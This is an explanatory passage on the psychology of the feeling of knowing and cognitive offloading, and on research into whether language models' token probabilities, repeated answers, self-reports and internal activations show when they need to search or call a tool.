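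The main evidence for this explanation is that the feeling predicts recognition at all. The estimates of Koriat's students also seem to support it. When they gave an answer, their average estimate was 95% if it was right and 84% if it was wrong, as though they could partly check it against a stored original. But right answers tend to come to mind faster than wrong ones, and the students may have taken speed as a sign of accuracy.

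The direct-access theory has more trouble explaining why certain questions mislead many people about what they know. If these illusions were random failures of a monitor, they should be scattered across questions.

#### Familiarity of the question

According to the second explanation, people judge whether they know something from the question rather than the answer. The psychologist Lynne Reder studied this with a task modelled on television game shows, in which contestants press a buzzer before they have the answer ready. Participants had to say very quickly whether they could answer a question, before deliberately searching their memory. Koriat reports that they could do this faster than they could retrieve the answer. Such an early signal would help a person decide whether to look something up before making any effort to remember it.

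In 1992 Reder and Frank Ritter used arithmetic to find out where the fast signal comes from. Participants repeatedly saw the same unfamiliar problems and gradually memorised some of the answers. Each time, they had less than a second to decide whether to retrieve the answer or calculate it. The researchers then changed the operation, for example from multiplication to addition, but kept the numbers. Participants often chose to retrieve the answers to these problems, which they had never seen, because the numbers were familiar.

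In a 1993 study by Janet Metcalfe, Bennett Schwartz and Scott Joaquim, participants had to recall the second word of a pair when given the first, called the cue. Repeating the cue beforehand strengthened their feeling of knowing the second word, even when it didn't make that word easier to recall. Koriat cites this as one of several studies in which exposure to the cue strengthened the feeling but exposure to the answer did not.

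These experiments don't entirely rule out the third explanation, because a cue that a person has seen with two partners may bring both to mind, and a familiar pair of numbers may bring back their old product. *Metamemory in a Familiar Place* (Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues, 2016) reports a more telling result. In two experiments, people had a stronger feeling of knowing when they made the judgement against a familiar background, and a stronger one still when the background matched the one they had seen while learning the material.

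The question about metal prices could produce the illusion this explanation predicts. Someone who often reads about gold, silver and New Delhi may feel that the answer is familiar, even though it appeared in a market report they have never seen. Some language models have internal features that respond to familiar names, so they may make a similar mistake.

#### What comes to mind

The third explanation, the *accessibility* account, is that people start trying to remember and notice how much comes to mind. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, tested this in three experiments. Participants tried to remember meaningless strings of letters, so Koriat could count how many letters each person produced and how many were right. In a later summary, *Knowing and the feeling of knowing*, Koriat (2005) explains that such fragments add to the feeling of knowing "whether they are correct or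 not". A person trying to recall a foreign word may remember that it is short and contains a *k*, and either detail strengthens the feeling that they know the word.

Wrong fragments add to the feeling of knowing as much as right ones do. Koriat argues that the feeling still predicts whether people know the answer because most of what comes to mind about a topic is true, so people who recall a lot about it tend to know the answer. The feeling should therefore stop predicting this on questions that bring mostly wrong answers to mind.

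Koriat designed the 1995 experiment to test this and deliberately included many misleading questions. For each question, Koriat measured how often students gave an answer and how often those answers were right. When asked for Bob Dylan's original family name, six of the 36 students answered, and all six correctly said Zimmerman. Fourteen answered when asked for the first Roman emperor, but none gave the correct answer, Augustus. Most of the answers were right for 52 questions and wrong for 37, and six questions had an even split.

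| Average gamma | All answers and blanks | Blanks only |
|---|---|---|
| All 95 questions | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Questions with mostly right answers | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Questions with mostly wrong answers | −0.05 | −0.05 |

On the misleading questions, the feeling didn't help students predict whether they would pick the right option. When it was strong, they estimated a 94% chance of being right but were right only 31% of the time, barely better than guessing.

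The column for blanks avoids a circular argument. Koriat used the students' answers to label the questions, so including those same answers could produce part of the pattern. Students who left a blank gave no answer, yet their feelings of knowing were also unreliable on the same questions. Apparently the wrong associations that led some students to a wrong answer gave others a false sense of knowing.

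Koriat also compared two sets of 37 questions that differed in how often students gave an answer, but not in how often those answers were right. When students couldn't answer a question, they had a stronger feeling that they knew the answer if it came from the set that was usually answered, but they were no better at recognising the right option.

People with the strongest feeling were predicted to do worst on misleading questions, which would have made gamma clearly negative, but it was not. Koriat suggests that a few students had good reasons for a strong feeling. For example, someone who has lived in Canberra knows that it is Australia's capital and can recall many true details about it. Such students would offset the misplaced confidence of those thinking of another city.

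It also remains unclear whether people are completely insensitive to the accuracy of what they recall. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) note in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* that earlier studies disagree. In their experiment with 26 people, those whose partial knowledge was more accurate were more likely to recognise the answer later.

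The familiarity and accessibility accounts can both be true. A person may first react to the words of the question and, if the words are familiar enough, try to remember the answer. The person then adjusts the first impression based on what comes to mind. Quick judgements would depend mainly on familiarity, and slower ones on both. Neither account requires direct access to memory, and both familiarity and accessibility can lead a person to skip a search on the questions where it would help most. For example, a student who is 94% sure of their answer to a misleading question has little reason to look it up.

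### Deciding to look something up

The feeling of knowing affects how long people keep trying to remember. In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, people who couldn't think of an answer took longer to give up when their feeling of knowing was stronger. This link did not appear when people guessed wrong, perhaps because the guess ended their search early.

Whether people search the internet also depends on what they expect to find there. Risko, Ferguson and McLean (2016), in *On retrieving information from external knowledge stores*, examine the feeling of knowing and the *feeling of findability*, a sense of how easy the answer would be to find. The two can differ for the same question. Most people would expect to find yesterday's silver price quickly but not the name of a medieval miller's wife, though they know neither. In the terms used for models, the feeling of knowing helps a person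 judge need, and the feeling of findability helps them judge gain.

In two experiments, the psychologist Liquin told adults that getting the answer to a trivia question would take either a little time and effort or a lot. The expected time and effort affected whether they decided to seek the answer, but not how curious they said they were.

People may also misjudge which gaps in their knowledge make them want to search. In a survey reported in *The tip-of-the-tongue state and curiosity* (Metcalfe, Schwartz and Bloom, 2017), people predicted that their urge to Google an answer would be equally strong whether they had no idea, thought they might recognise it or had it on the tip of their tongue. These predictions are weak evidence of what people do.

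#### Does having the internet make people less willing to answer?

In 2015 Amanda Ferguson, David McLean and Evan Risko at the University of Waterloo in Canada tested whether internet access changes what people say they know. They asked about 100 people questions that included very easy ones, such as the capital of France (Fortune, 2015). According to The Journal (2016), participants only had to say whether they knew each answer. For half of the study they had internet access and had to look up any answer they said they didn't know. With access, they were about 5% more likely to say "I don't know", and in some contexts they also felt that they knew less.

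The increase need not mean that people's sense of what they knew had changed. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer has a good reason to say "I don't know" when they can then find the right answer online, but gains nothing by saying it without the internet. Risko suggests that finding out is also rewarding in itself, which would make people less willing to give an answer that might be wrong.

Looking things up when slightly unsure would make sense if people felt unsure about the questions they couldn't answer. Michalkova et al. (2022), in *Drivers of information needs*, used a procedure like Hart's to study when 24 people felt a need to search. Participants sometimes failed to recognise answers they had expected to recognise, so some would have felt no need for a search that could have corrected them.

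### Paying for a hint

Psychologists use the term *cognitive offloading* for relying on something outside the head, such as a list or a phone, to reduce demands on memory. Experiments on offloading can set a penalty for using this help, so researchers can compare people's choices with the best ones.

Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, ran four such experiments with 27, 27, 40 and 40 people. In the first, participants studied three lists of 40 word pairs. Half the pairs were easy, because the words were related, and half were difficult. Participants saw each pair for three seconds and then decided whether to save it on the computer. They could save at most 20 pairs per list.

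Participants then saw the first word of each pair and had to type the second. They earned 20 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. On half of the trials they had to rely on memory, and on the rest they could give up 3 points for help. If they had saved the pair, the help showed them the first two letters of the answer. If they hadn't, they still lost the 3 points but saw no letters.

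Participants saved the pairs they were most likely to forget, choosing 75% of the difficult ones and 15% of the easy ones. They also asked for help more often on difficult pairs, and the hints improved their scores. The second and third experiments, one in a laboratory and one online, produced much the same results.

Participants in these two experiments and the fourth also reported how confident they were before each answer. In the fourth, the computer saved every pair so that a hint was always available. People with lower average confidence asked for help more often, even after the researchers adjusted for memory ability.

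| Experiment | People | Correlation between confidence and asking for help | After adjusting for memory performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, in a laboratory | 27 | −0.78 | −0.66 |
| Third, online | 40 | −0.62 | −0.51 |
| Fourth, online, every pair saved | 40 | −0.84 | −0.43 |

The correlations are strong, but the groups were small, and the researchers did not change people's confidence to see whether their requests for help also changed. Some people may dislike both relying on memory and saying they are sure.

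#### Did people buy enough hints?

Hu and colleagues calculated when using a hint raises the expected score. A right answer scores 40 points more than a wrong one, so a hint that deducts 3 points is worth using if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 3/40, or 7.5 percentage points. The same rule applies to a model's search, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a deduction of 0.15 for searching.

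The researchers then fitted several mathematical models to participants' choices. The best one assumed that people expect a hint to help less when their own memory is stronger. According to this model, people in the fourth experiment asked for help when their chance of recalling the word was below 62% and otherwise answered alone.

That line was too low according to the fitted model's estimates, in which hints raised the chance of success by about 50 percentage points on easy pairs and 20 on difficult ones. If hints helped that much regardless of how strong a person's memory was, up to the limit of 100%, asking would have been worthwhile whenever the chance of recall was below 92.5%. People therefore seem to have asked for help too rarely. However, they saw hints only when they asked for them, which was mostly when their memory was weak, so the benefit on other trials is an extrapolation.

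### Setting reminders

People also choose between relying on memory and setting a reminder for things they must do later. In *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, Boldt and Gilbert (2019) analysed data from 363 people who did an online task. In each trial, participants had to drag ten numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box, except for three that had to go to a different side. An arithmetic question interrupted the task to make these exceptions harder to remember.

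In the first phase, participants had to rely on memory. In the second, they could move the three special circles close to the correct side at the start, so that their positions served as reminders. The researchers explained this trick to 188 people and left the other 175 to discover it. After a correction for accidental moves, those who were told the trick set reminders for 53% of the special circles, and the others for 39%. Across both groups, the share of special circles moved correctly rose from 83% to 88%.

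People who were less confident about the first phase set more reminders in the second, regardless of how well they had actually done. This was true both of those who had been told about the trick (standardised coefficient −0.21) and of those who hadn't (−0.38). A coefficient of −0.38 means that, at equal performance, people who were one standard deviation less confident set 0.38 standard deviations more reminders.

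Boldt and Gilbert also describe an earlier experiment in which people's confidence in an unrelated visual task predicted how many reminders they set. This suggests that part of the effect comes from general self-doubt, which affects how much help a person uses overall but doesn't show which items they need help with.

Participants in the 2019 study predicted, on average, that they would move 75% of the special circles correctly, but they moved 85% correctly. We would expect people who underestimate their memory in this way to set more reminders than they need.

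#### When reminders cost more than they are worth

In 2020, Sam Gilbert and other colleagues tested this directly with a similar memory task, in which participants could earn the full reward for each item they remembered unaided or a smaller reward for each item they remembered with reminders. If a person remembers 60% of items unaided and 95% with reminders, and the full reward is 10 points, relying on memory earns an average of 6 points per item. Using reminders earns more only if each remembered item is worth more than about 6.3 points, because 0.95 × 6.3 is about 6.

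Participants chose reminders too often, even though doing so lost them money. The bias was stronger in people who underestimated their own memory, and it disappeared when the researchers told participants which option was likely to pay better. But underconfidence did not fully explain the bias. Some people may choose reminders to save the effort of remembering, which can be reasonable even if it earns less.

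Together with the fourth experiment by Hu and colleagues, this result makes it hard to say whether people in general rely on outside help too much or too little. Participants seem to have asked for too few hints in one task and used too many reminders in another. After a hint, people still had to complete the word, whereas a reminder left them almost nothing to do. They also asked for hints one at a time but chose a reminder strategy for a whole trial. In both tasks, confidence was related to how much help people used, but it did not lead them to use the best amount.

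### How the way people learn affects looking up

Someone who has learned a fact well should need to look it up less. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* (Donet, Marshall and Serra, 2025) tested whether the way people learn a fact also affects how often they look it up. Participants learned made-up Dutch translations of English words. One group typed each pair repeatedly, while the other invented a mental link between the words, such as connecting "chicken" with *kip* through the "cheep" of a chick.

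In the first experiment, which analyzed data from 102 people, everyone studied until they had recalled all 20 pairs correctly at least once. After five minutes of arithmetic, they took a final test. If they clicked "Don't know", they saw a picture of a Google Translate page with the answer.

| Average per person | Learned with mental links | Learned by repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 20 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
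| Wrong answers | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Answers looked up | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Seconds before looking up | 13.8 | 8.4 |

People who had used mental links looked up fewer answers and spent longer trying to remember before they did. The accessibility account could explain this, because a half-remembered link gives a person something to work with and a reason to keep trying. But these people also remembered slightly more, so better memory may partly explain why they looked up fewer answers.

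The second experiment, with 124 people in the analysis, tested getting help separately from skipping a question. In one part of the final test, people could answer or get help. In another they could answer or skip, and in the last they could do any of the three. The test also included some words they had never studied.

When people could answer, get help or skip, those who did not answer chose help over skipping for 72% of the words they had studied and 63% of those they had not. If need alone had guided them, they would have chosen help more often for the unstudied words, which nobody could know. People may have been more interested in recovering something they had once known. They also took about a second longer to choose help than to skip, which fits the idea that they gave up quickly on words that brought nothing to mind.

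The experiment also provides evidence on whether access to help makes people less willing to answer. Donet and colleagues say their results support the Waterloo finding, but their most direct comparison does not. For studied words, people declined to answer about as often when they could get help as when they could only skip. They declined more often when they could do either, but that part of the test always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. The two studies also differ because the Waterloo study asked questions people might never have known the answer to, while Donet and colleagues tested words people had studied minutes earlier.

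### Do hard questions make people think of Google?

Some researchers have claimed more broadly that people rely on the internet so much to remember things that they think of it automatically when they don't know something. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner offered evidence for this in a 2011 paper in *Science*. People answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colour in which various words appeared. After hard questions they were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", as if the word's meaning had distracted them. This became known as the "Google Stroop effect", after a classic test in which a word's meaning interferes with naming its colour.

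A large project that repeated experiments from *Science* and *Nature* found no sign of the effect in 234 people. Sparrow objected that the repeat differed from the original in important ways, because it showed each word several times and used outdated computer terms.

Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, tested for the effect again, taking these objections into account. The study of 117 people in Germany used new internet words, showed each word only once and, as in the original, made people remember a six-digit number during every trial. After hard questions, people took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to other words, so the internet words did not slow them down.

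Hesselmann's main analysis covered 89 people. It left out those over 44 to match the original study's student sample, a departure from the preregistered plan. In this analysis, the data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. With everyone included, they were about nine times more likely, so the exclusion did not create the result.

The original paper was also unclear about whether 46 or 69 people took part, and a central comparison used only four words: Google, Yahoo, Target and Nike. Each person saw each word only once after hard questions and once after easy ones, so the measurements were very noisy.

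Of the 78 people Hesselmann asked how they would normally deal with a hard question, 73% said they would look it up online, 18% would ask someone and 9% would leave it. Expecting to be able to look something up later can change how people learn. Donet and colleagues describe an experiment in which people spent less time studying word lists when they expected to have them during the test. They remembered less when the list was unexpectedly unavailable, probably because they had made less effort to learn it.

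## Signals inside a model that it does not know

Researchers have looked for a language model's equivalent of the feeling of knowing in the probabilities it computes as it writes, its answers when asked the same question several times, its statements about what it knows, and its internal activity. These signals help estimate whether the model needs to look something up, but they don't show whether a search would find the answer.

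### Token probabilities

A model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Of the signs that a model is unsure, these probabilities take the least computation to obtain. A model that gives "gold" 60% and "silver" 40% is less sure than one that gives "gold" 99% and "silver" 1%. A common measure of this uncertainty is *entropy*, the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible tokens, which is 0.97 bits in the first case and 0.08 bits in the second.

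FLARE, a method from 2023, uses token probabilities to decide when to search. When a token's probability falls below a threshold, the system retrieves documents, rewrites the text and continues until the next uncertain token (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025). That 2025 paper, *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve, using Llama 3.1 8B, a copy of Wikipedia and 500 questions from each of six datasets. FLARE needed between two and five model calls per question. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it got 45.0% right, compared with 44.6% for never retrieving and 49.6% for retrieving once on every question.

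A simpler method did better. The model drafts a whole answer, and the system retrieves once if any token's entropy exceeds a threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this method answered 65.0% of questions correctly while retrieving for only 22% of them, compared with 63.6% correct when never retrieving and 61.0% when always retrieving. On HotpotQA, where most answers require combining two facts, it retrieved for 99% of questions.

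Token probabilities can make a model look less or more reliable than it is. A model that consistently gives gold as the answer to a question might still begin with "Gold", "The" or "It", and splitting the probability among these words makes it look unsure. DRAGIN, a later method, ignores common words to reduce this problem. A model can also give a high probability to a popular falsehood it has learned. Developers can't use token probabilities if a commercial service doesn't reveal them.

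### Agreement between repeated answers

A system can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and compare the answers. Ten answers of "the Arms Trade Treaty" suggest that the model has the fact in memory, while six of "gold" and four of "silver" suggest a guess. This avoids the wording problem if the system can tell that "gold" and "the metal was gold" mean the same thing. It also works without access to the model's internals.

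The drawback of comparing several answers is that each extra answer requires another model call. Rowen, one of the methods that Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested, compares answers across English and Chinese and across different models. Its full version used about 55 model calls per question on Natural Questions and got 49.4% right, slightly below the score for retrieving every time.

A method that measured only the similarity between sampled answers scored 51.2% and retrieved for 58% of questions. The paper lists it at 1.6 model calls per question, which is roughly one answer from memory plus 0.58 answers after retrieval. The count therefore seems to leave out the repeated answers the method depends on.

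Agreement shows that a model is consistent, but its answers can still be wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, the method won't trigger a search. The same happens when a fact has changed since training and the model keeps giving the old answer.

### Asking the model

A system can also ask the model how confident it is, or whether it needs a tool. This takes only a few extra tokens, but the replies are often unreliable. For example, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was far too high in the Calibrate-Then-Act tests until the researchers recalibrated it.

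Before four small Qwen3 and Llama models answered questions, Cheng and colleagues asked them to say "yes" or "no" to whether a tool was necessary. One test used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B said "no" to all of them, though it had failed 228 of them at least once in ten attempts. For the other three models, the researchers measured how well the replies matched actual need using the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.19.

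Asking also changed 18% to 49% of the models' tool-use decisions across factual and arithmetic questions, compared with when nobody asked. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's reply describes what it would have done if not asked.

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they knew the answer. The estimates were good on the kinds of question used in training but less well calibrated on new kinds of task. Such training also requires a large set of questions labeled by whether the model answered them correctly, and another model would need a new set.

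### Probes

As a model reads a question, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's *activations*, also known as hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that reads them, and the model itself needs no further training. Building one takes three steps:

1. Ask the model many questions without tools, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each question, before the model writes anything.
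3. Fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum predicts which questions the model gets wrong.

For a linear probe, the prediction is

chance that the model needs help = σ(w · h + b)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and σ a function that turns any number into a probability.

A probe can run before the model writes anything, and it adds almost no computing time. But it requires access to the model's activations, so for most commercial models only the developer can build one.

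Some of the signal that probes detect carries over to new questions. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained linear probes on trivia questions, using open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, more accurately than the models' stated confidence did. The signal takes some processing to form, since probes in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) were much more accurate at the middle layers than at the early ones.

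Probes are weaker when a model reasons at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.64 for a linear probe on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting. A small neural network probe on the same model reached 0.76, which suggests that some of the information was in a form a linear probe couldn't capture.

### Features that respond to known names

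A probe can predict a model's errors without revealing what in the model it responds to. For questions about people, places and works, it responds partly to whether the model recognises the name.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this with *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* chosen from thousands. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they excluded the rest.

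Across all four types, some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features for unknown names also responded more often to the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by changing the features' strength while Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly every question, and removing it made the model decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent a fact about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

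The features seem to work partly by controlling *attention*, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. When the unknown-name feature is strong, the parts of the model that fetch facts about a name take less information from that name.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines by default because any user question activates a group of "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin strengthens them. When the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers asked the same question about Batkin and activated the known-answer features, the model named a seemingly random sport.

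This account is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They also say their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

Recognising a person's name is different from knowing a particular fact about them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less well known and co-wrote the study, it said it could not confidently name one.

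In the Karpathy case, some of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The familiar name probably switched off the default refusal, so the model produced the most plausible title it could. People make a similar mistake when familiar words in a question strengthen their feeling of knowing the answer.

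*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such errors are when Llama 3 8B is given 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Training text links Obama closely with Chicago, so a model may name Chicago instead of Honolulu.

For each answer, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than the average right answer did, they counted it as coming from an association with the subject. 1,406 of the 8,787 wrong answers met this criterion.

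Existing detection methods were poor at telling these errors from right answers, with AUROCs of about 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the remaining errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, and are a much weaker sign of whether the result is true. Some of the similarity between these errors and right answers follows from how they sorted the errors, but they also found it in parts of the model they had not used for the sorting.

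A system that searches only when the model shows signs of not knowing would often miss errors from association. This is a serious weakness because these errors are more common on well-known subjects, which users often ask about. They made up 14% of answers about the most viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 1% of answers about the least viewed.

### Using a probe to decide

An imperfect signal could still help if the model makes better decisions with it than without it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool to test this. It has 18 simulated environments, each with its own tools, and 2,700 test tasks. Six environments test calculation, six test knowledge and six test step-by-step procedures such as tracing a computer program. Three environments require a chain of three tool calls.

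Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. For example, one easy knowledge task is to name the capital of France, and a hard one is to give the year of the Accord of Velmorath, a treaty the researchers made up so that no model could know the answer. Without tools, the six Qwen3 and Llama models they tested solved an average of 69% of easy tasks and 16% of hard ones.

#### Why asking for fewer calls is a blunt tool

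With tools available and no special instructions, the models made between about 2,100 and 4,400 tool calls on 2,250 tasks designed to need a single step. Sun and colleagues then told the models that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly.

On easy tasks, this instruction cut Qwen3-4B's calls by 0.84 per task and its accuracy by 14.5 percentage points. On hard tasks, it cut calls by 0.48 per task and accuracy by 20.3 points. Accuracy therefore fell by about 17 points per call removed on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Across the six models, the average drop per call removed was 11 points on easy tasks and 32 on hard ones. The model dropped both necessary and unnecessary calls, and it could seldom solve a hard task without one.

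The pattern did not hold for every model. Llama-3.3-70B made fewer calls and lost only 0.2 points on hard tasks. A milder instruction to use tools "only if necessary" reduced calls by an average of only 0.06 per task across the six models, but it cut Qwen3-4B's calls by 13% and its accuracy by 3.5 points.

Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool also gave mixed results. It reduced how much accuracy Qwen3-14B lost by making fewer tool calls. But the two Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

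#### Probe&Prefill

Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe on each model's activations to predict, before the model generated any text, whether a task needed a tool. They forced the model to answer each task once without tools and labelled the task as needing a tool if the answer was wrong. With 900 training tasks, the probes had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 on the 2,250 test tasks. With only 90, every probe still had an AUROC above 0.81.

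Their method, Probe&Prefill, uses the probe to start the model's reply:

1. The model reads the task, as it would anyway, and software copies the activations at the last token from every layer.
2. The probe turns them into a probability that the model needs a tool.
3. If the probability is below a threshold, the software begins the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins with "I need to use a tool for this question."
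4. The model continues from that sentence. It can still do the opposite.

Raising the threshold makes the model skip more calls, so a developer can adjust the balance between cost and accuracy. With a threshold of 0.5, the results were:

| Model | Calls on 2,250 tasks, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,709 → 2,128 | 88.2% → 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,118 → 1,309 | 89.2% → 88.5% |
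| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 → 1,227 | 93.7% → 92.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,404 → 1,155 | 94.1% → 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,708 → 2,381 | 79.5% → 69.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 → 2,871 | 83.1% → 88.3% |

On average, the method cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. Sun and colleagues' project page gives an older figure of 48%. The models made about 1.3 calls per task without the method and 0.48 fewer with it, so 38% fits the results better.

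The averages do not show how much the results varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 10 points, and about as much at every threshold up to 0.5, so the added sentence itself seems to have caused the drop. Llama-3.3-70B became more accurate, but its number of calls barely changed between the lowest and highest thresholds. Because the model largely did not follow the probe's recommendations, its improvement is weak evidence for the probe. The results for the Qwen3 models are stronger evidence.

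The researchers also replaced the probe with other signals on Qwen3-4B and left the rest of the method unchanged. The table gives accuracy, with calls per task in brackets, at two levels of tool use.

| Signal | More calls | Fewer calls |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90.4% (0.76) | 84.8% (0.46) |
| Asking whether it can solve the task without tools | 87.1% (0.76) | 81.4% (0.50) |
| Stated confidence | 89.5% (1.03) | 82.4% (0.52) |
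| Probability of starting a tool call | 85.6% (0.76) | 78.4% (0.45) |

The probe did best at both levels. Stated confidence had no setting close to 0.76 calls because the model gave the same confidence for so many tasks. The model's inclination to call a tool was the worst signal, which suggests that it is a poor guide to whether the model needs one.

#### Ordinary factual questions

The need for a tool is unusually easy to detect in When2Tool. Twelve-digit numbers and made-up names look difficult, and a probe could learn to spot them without detecting what the model knows. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At similar numbers of calls, Qwen3-4B reached 82.2% accuracy with this probe and 84.8% with the original. The original probe therefore seems to detect something more than difficulty, but the researchers say they can't rule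 out that it relies partly on cues to difficulty.

For Qwen3-4B with a search tool, new probes trained separately on each of six existing sets of factual questions had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84, well below those on When2Tool. On Natural Questions, the method cut searches by 6% and lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 42.0%.

On HotpotQA, the probe halved the number of searches, from 802 to 404 on 250 questions, and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%. But telling the model that it had to use the tool cut searches further, to 367, with no loss of accuracy, so much of the saving was evidently available without a probe. The threshold reported for each dataset was also the best one, chosen after the test results were known, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would be in use.

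### Recognising a need and acting on it

Cheng and colleagues examined why models often decide wrongly whether to use a tool, even though a probe can read from their activations whether they need one. They compared whether each model needed a tool, based on its ten unaided attempts, with whether it chose to use one when available. The two did not match on 30.8% to 41.8% of TruthfulQA questions and 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems.

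Models used tools they didn't need and failed to use tools they did, and sometimes one model made both errors. Qwen3-8B used the calculator on 1,526 of 4,000 problems that it could reliably solve alone, and skipped it on only 140 where it needed help. On TruthfulQA, it failed to search on 146 of the 215 questions where it needed to, and searched unnecessarily on 108 others.

All four models would have had fewer mismatches on TruthfulQA if they had never searched. For Qwen3-8B, the rate would have been 26% instead of 31%. This shows that the models' decisions to search had little to do with whether they needed to. Never searching isn't necessarily the better policy, though, because the measure counts unnecessary and missed searches equally, and a missed search is usually worse.

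Cheng and colleagues trained two linear probes on each model to find where the decisions went wrong. One predicted whether the model needed a tool, and the other predicted whether it would call one. Each probe's weights define a direction in the model's activation space. If the model called tools based on need, the two directions should be similar. They were nearly unrelated at the last token and in the late layers, which determine what the model writes next. In Llama-3.1-70B, their similarity was −0.02 on arithmetic and 0.03 on TruthfulQA, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

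Low similarity is weak evidence by itself, since many different weights can fit a few hundred questions about equally well. Cheng and colleagues therefore also traced individual questions through Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most mismatches, the need probe was right and the model acted against it, even when the probe's prediction was nearly certain. They call this a *knowing-doing gap*.

"Knowing" may be too strong a word, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along the action direction, they corrected between 66% and 100% of its wrong decisions, which shows that this direction affects behaviour. They had no comparable test for the need direction and say the evidence for it is only correlational.

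They also tested using the need probe to control the models' tool calls. On questions outside the probe's training data, software forced a call when the probe predicted that the tool was needed and blocked it otherwise.

| Model | Questions | Mismatches before | Mismatches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
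| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% |

The models had to follow the probe, so the remaining mismatches are the probe's errors. On factual questions, the probe was wrong about one time in five for Qwen3-8B and one in six for Llama-3.1-8B. Using the signal better would help a lot, but the signal also needs to improve.

### How readable is the signal?

Sun and colleagues report that a model's need for a tool can be read clearly from its activations. Cheng and colleagues also found a clear signal on arithmetic, but a much weaker one on TruthfulQA. They tested probes on Llama-3.1-70B at every layer for each of the last five tokens of the question. On arithmetic, probes at 86% of these positions reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.4, which they consider moderate to good, compared with 40% on TruthfulQA.

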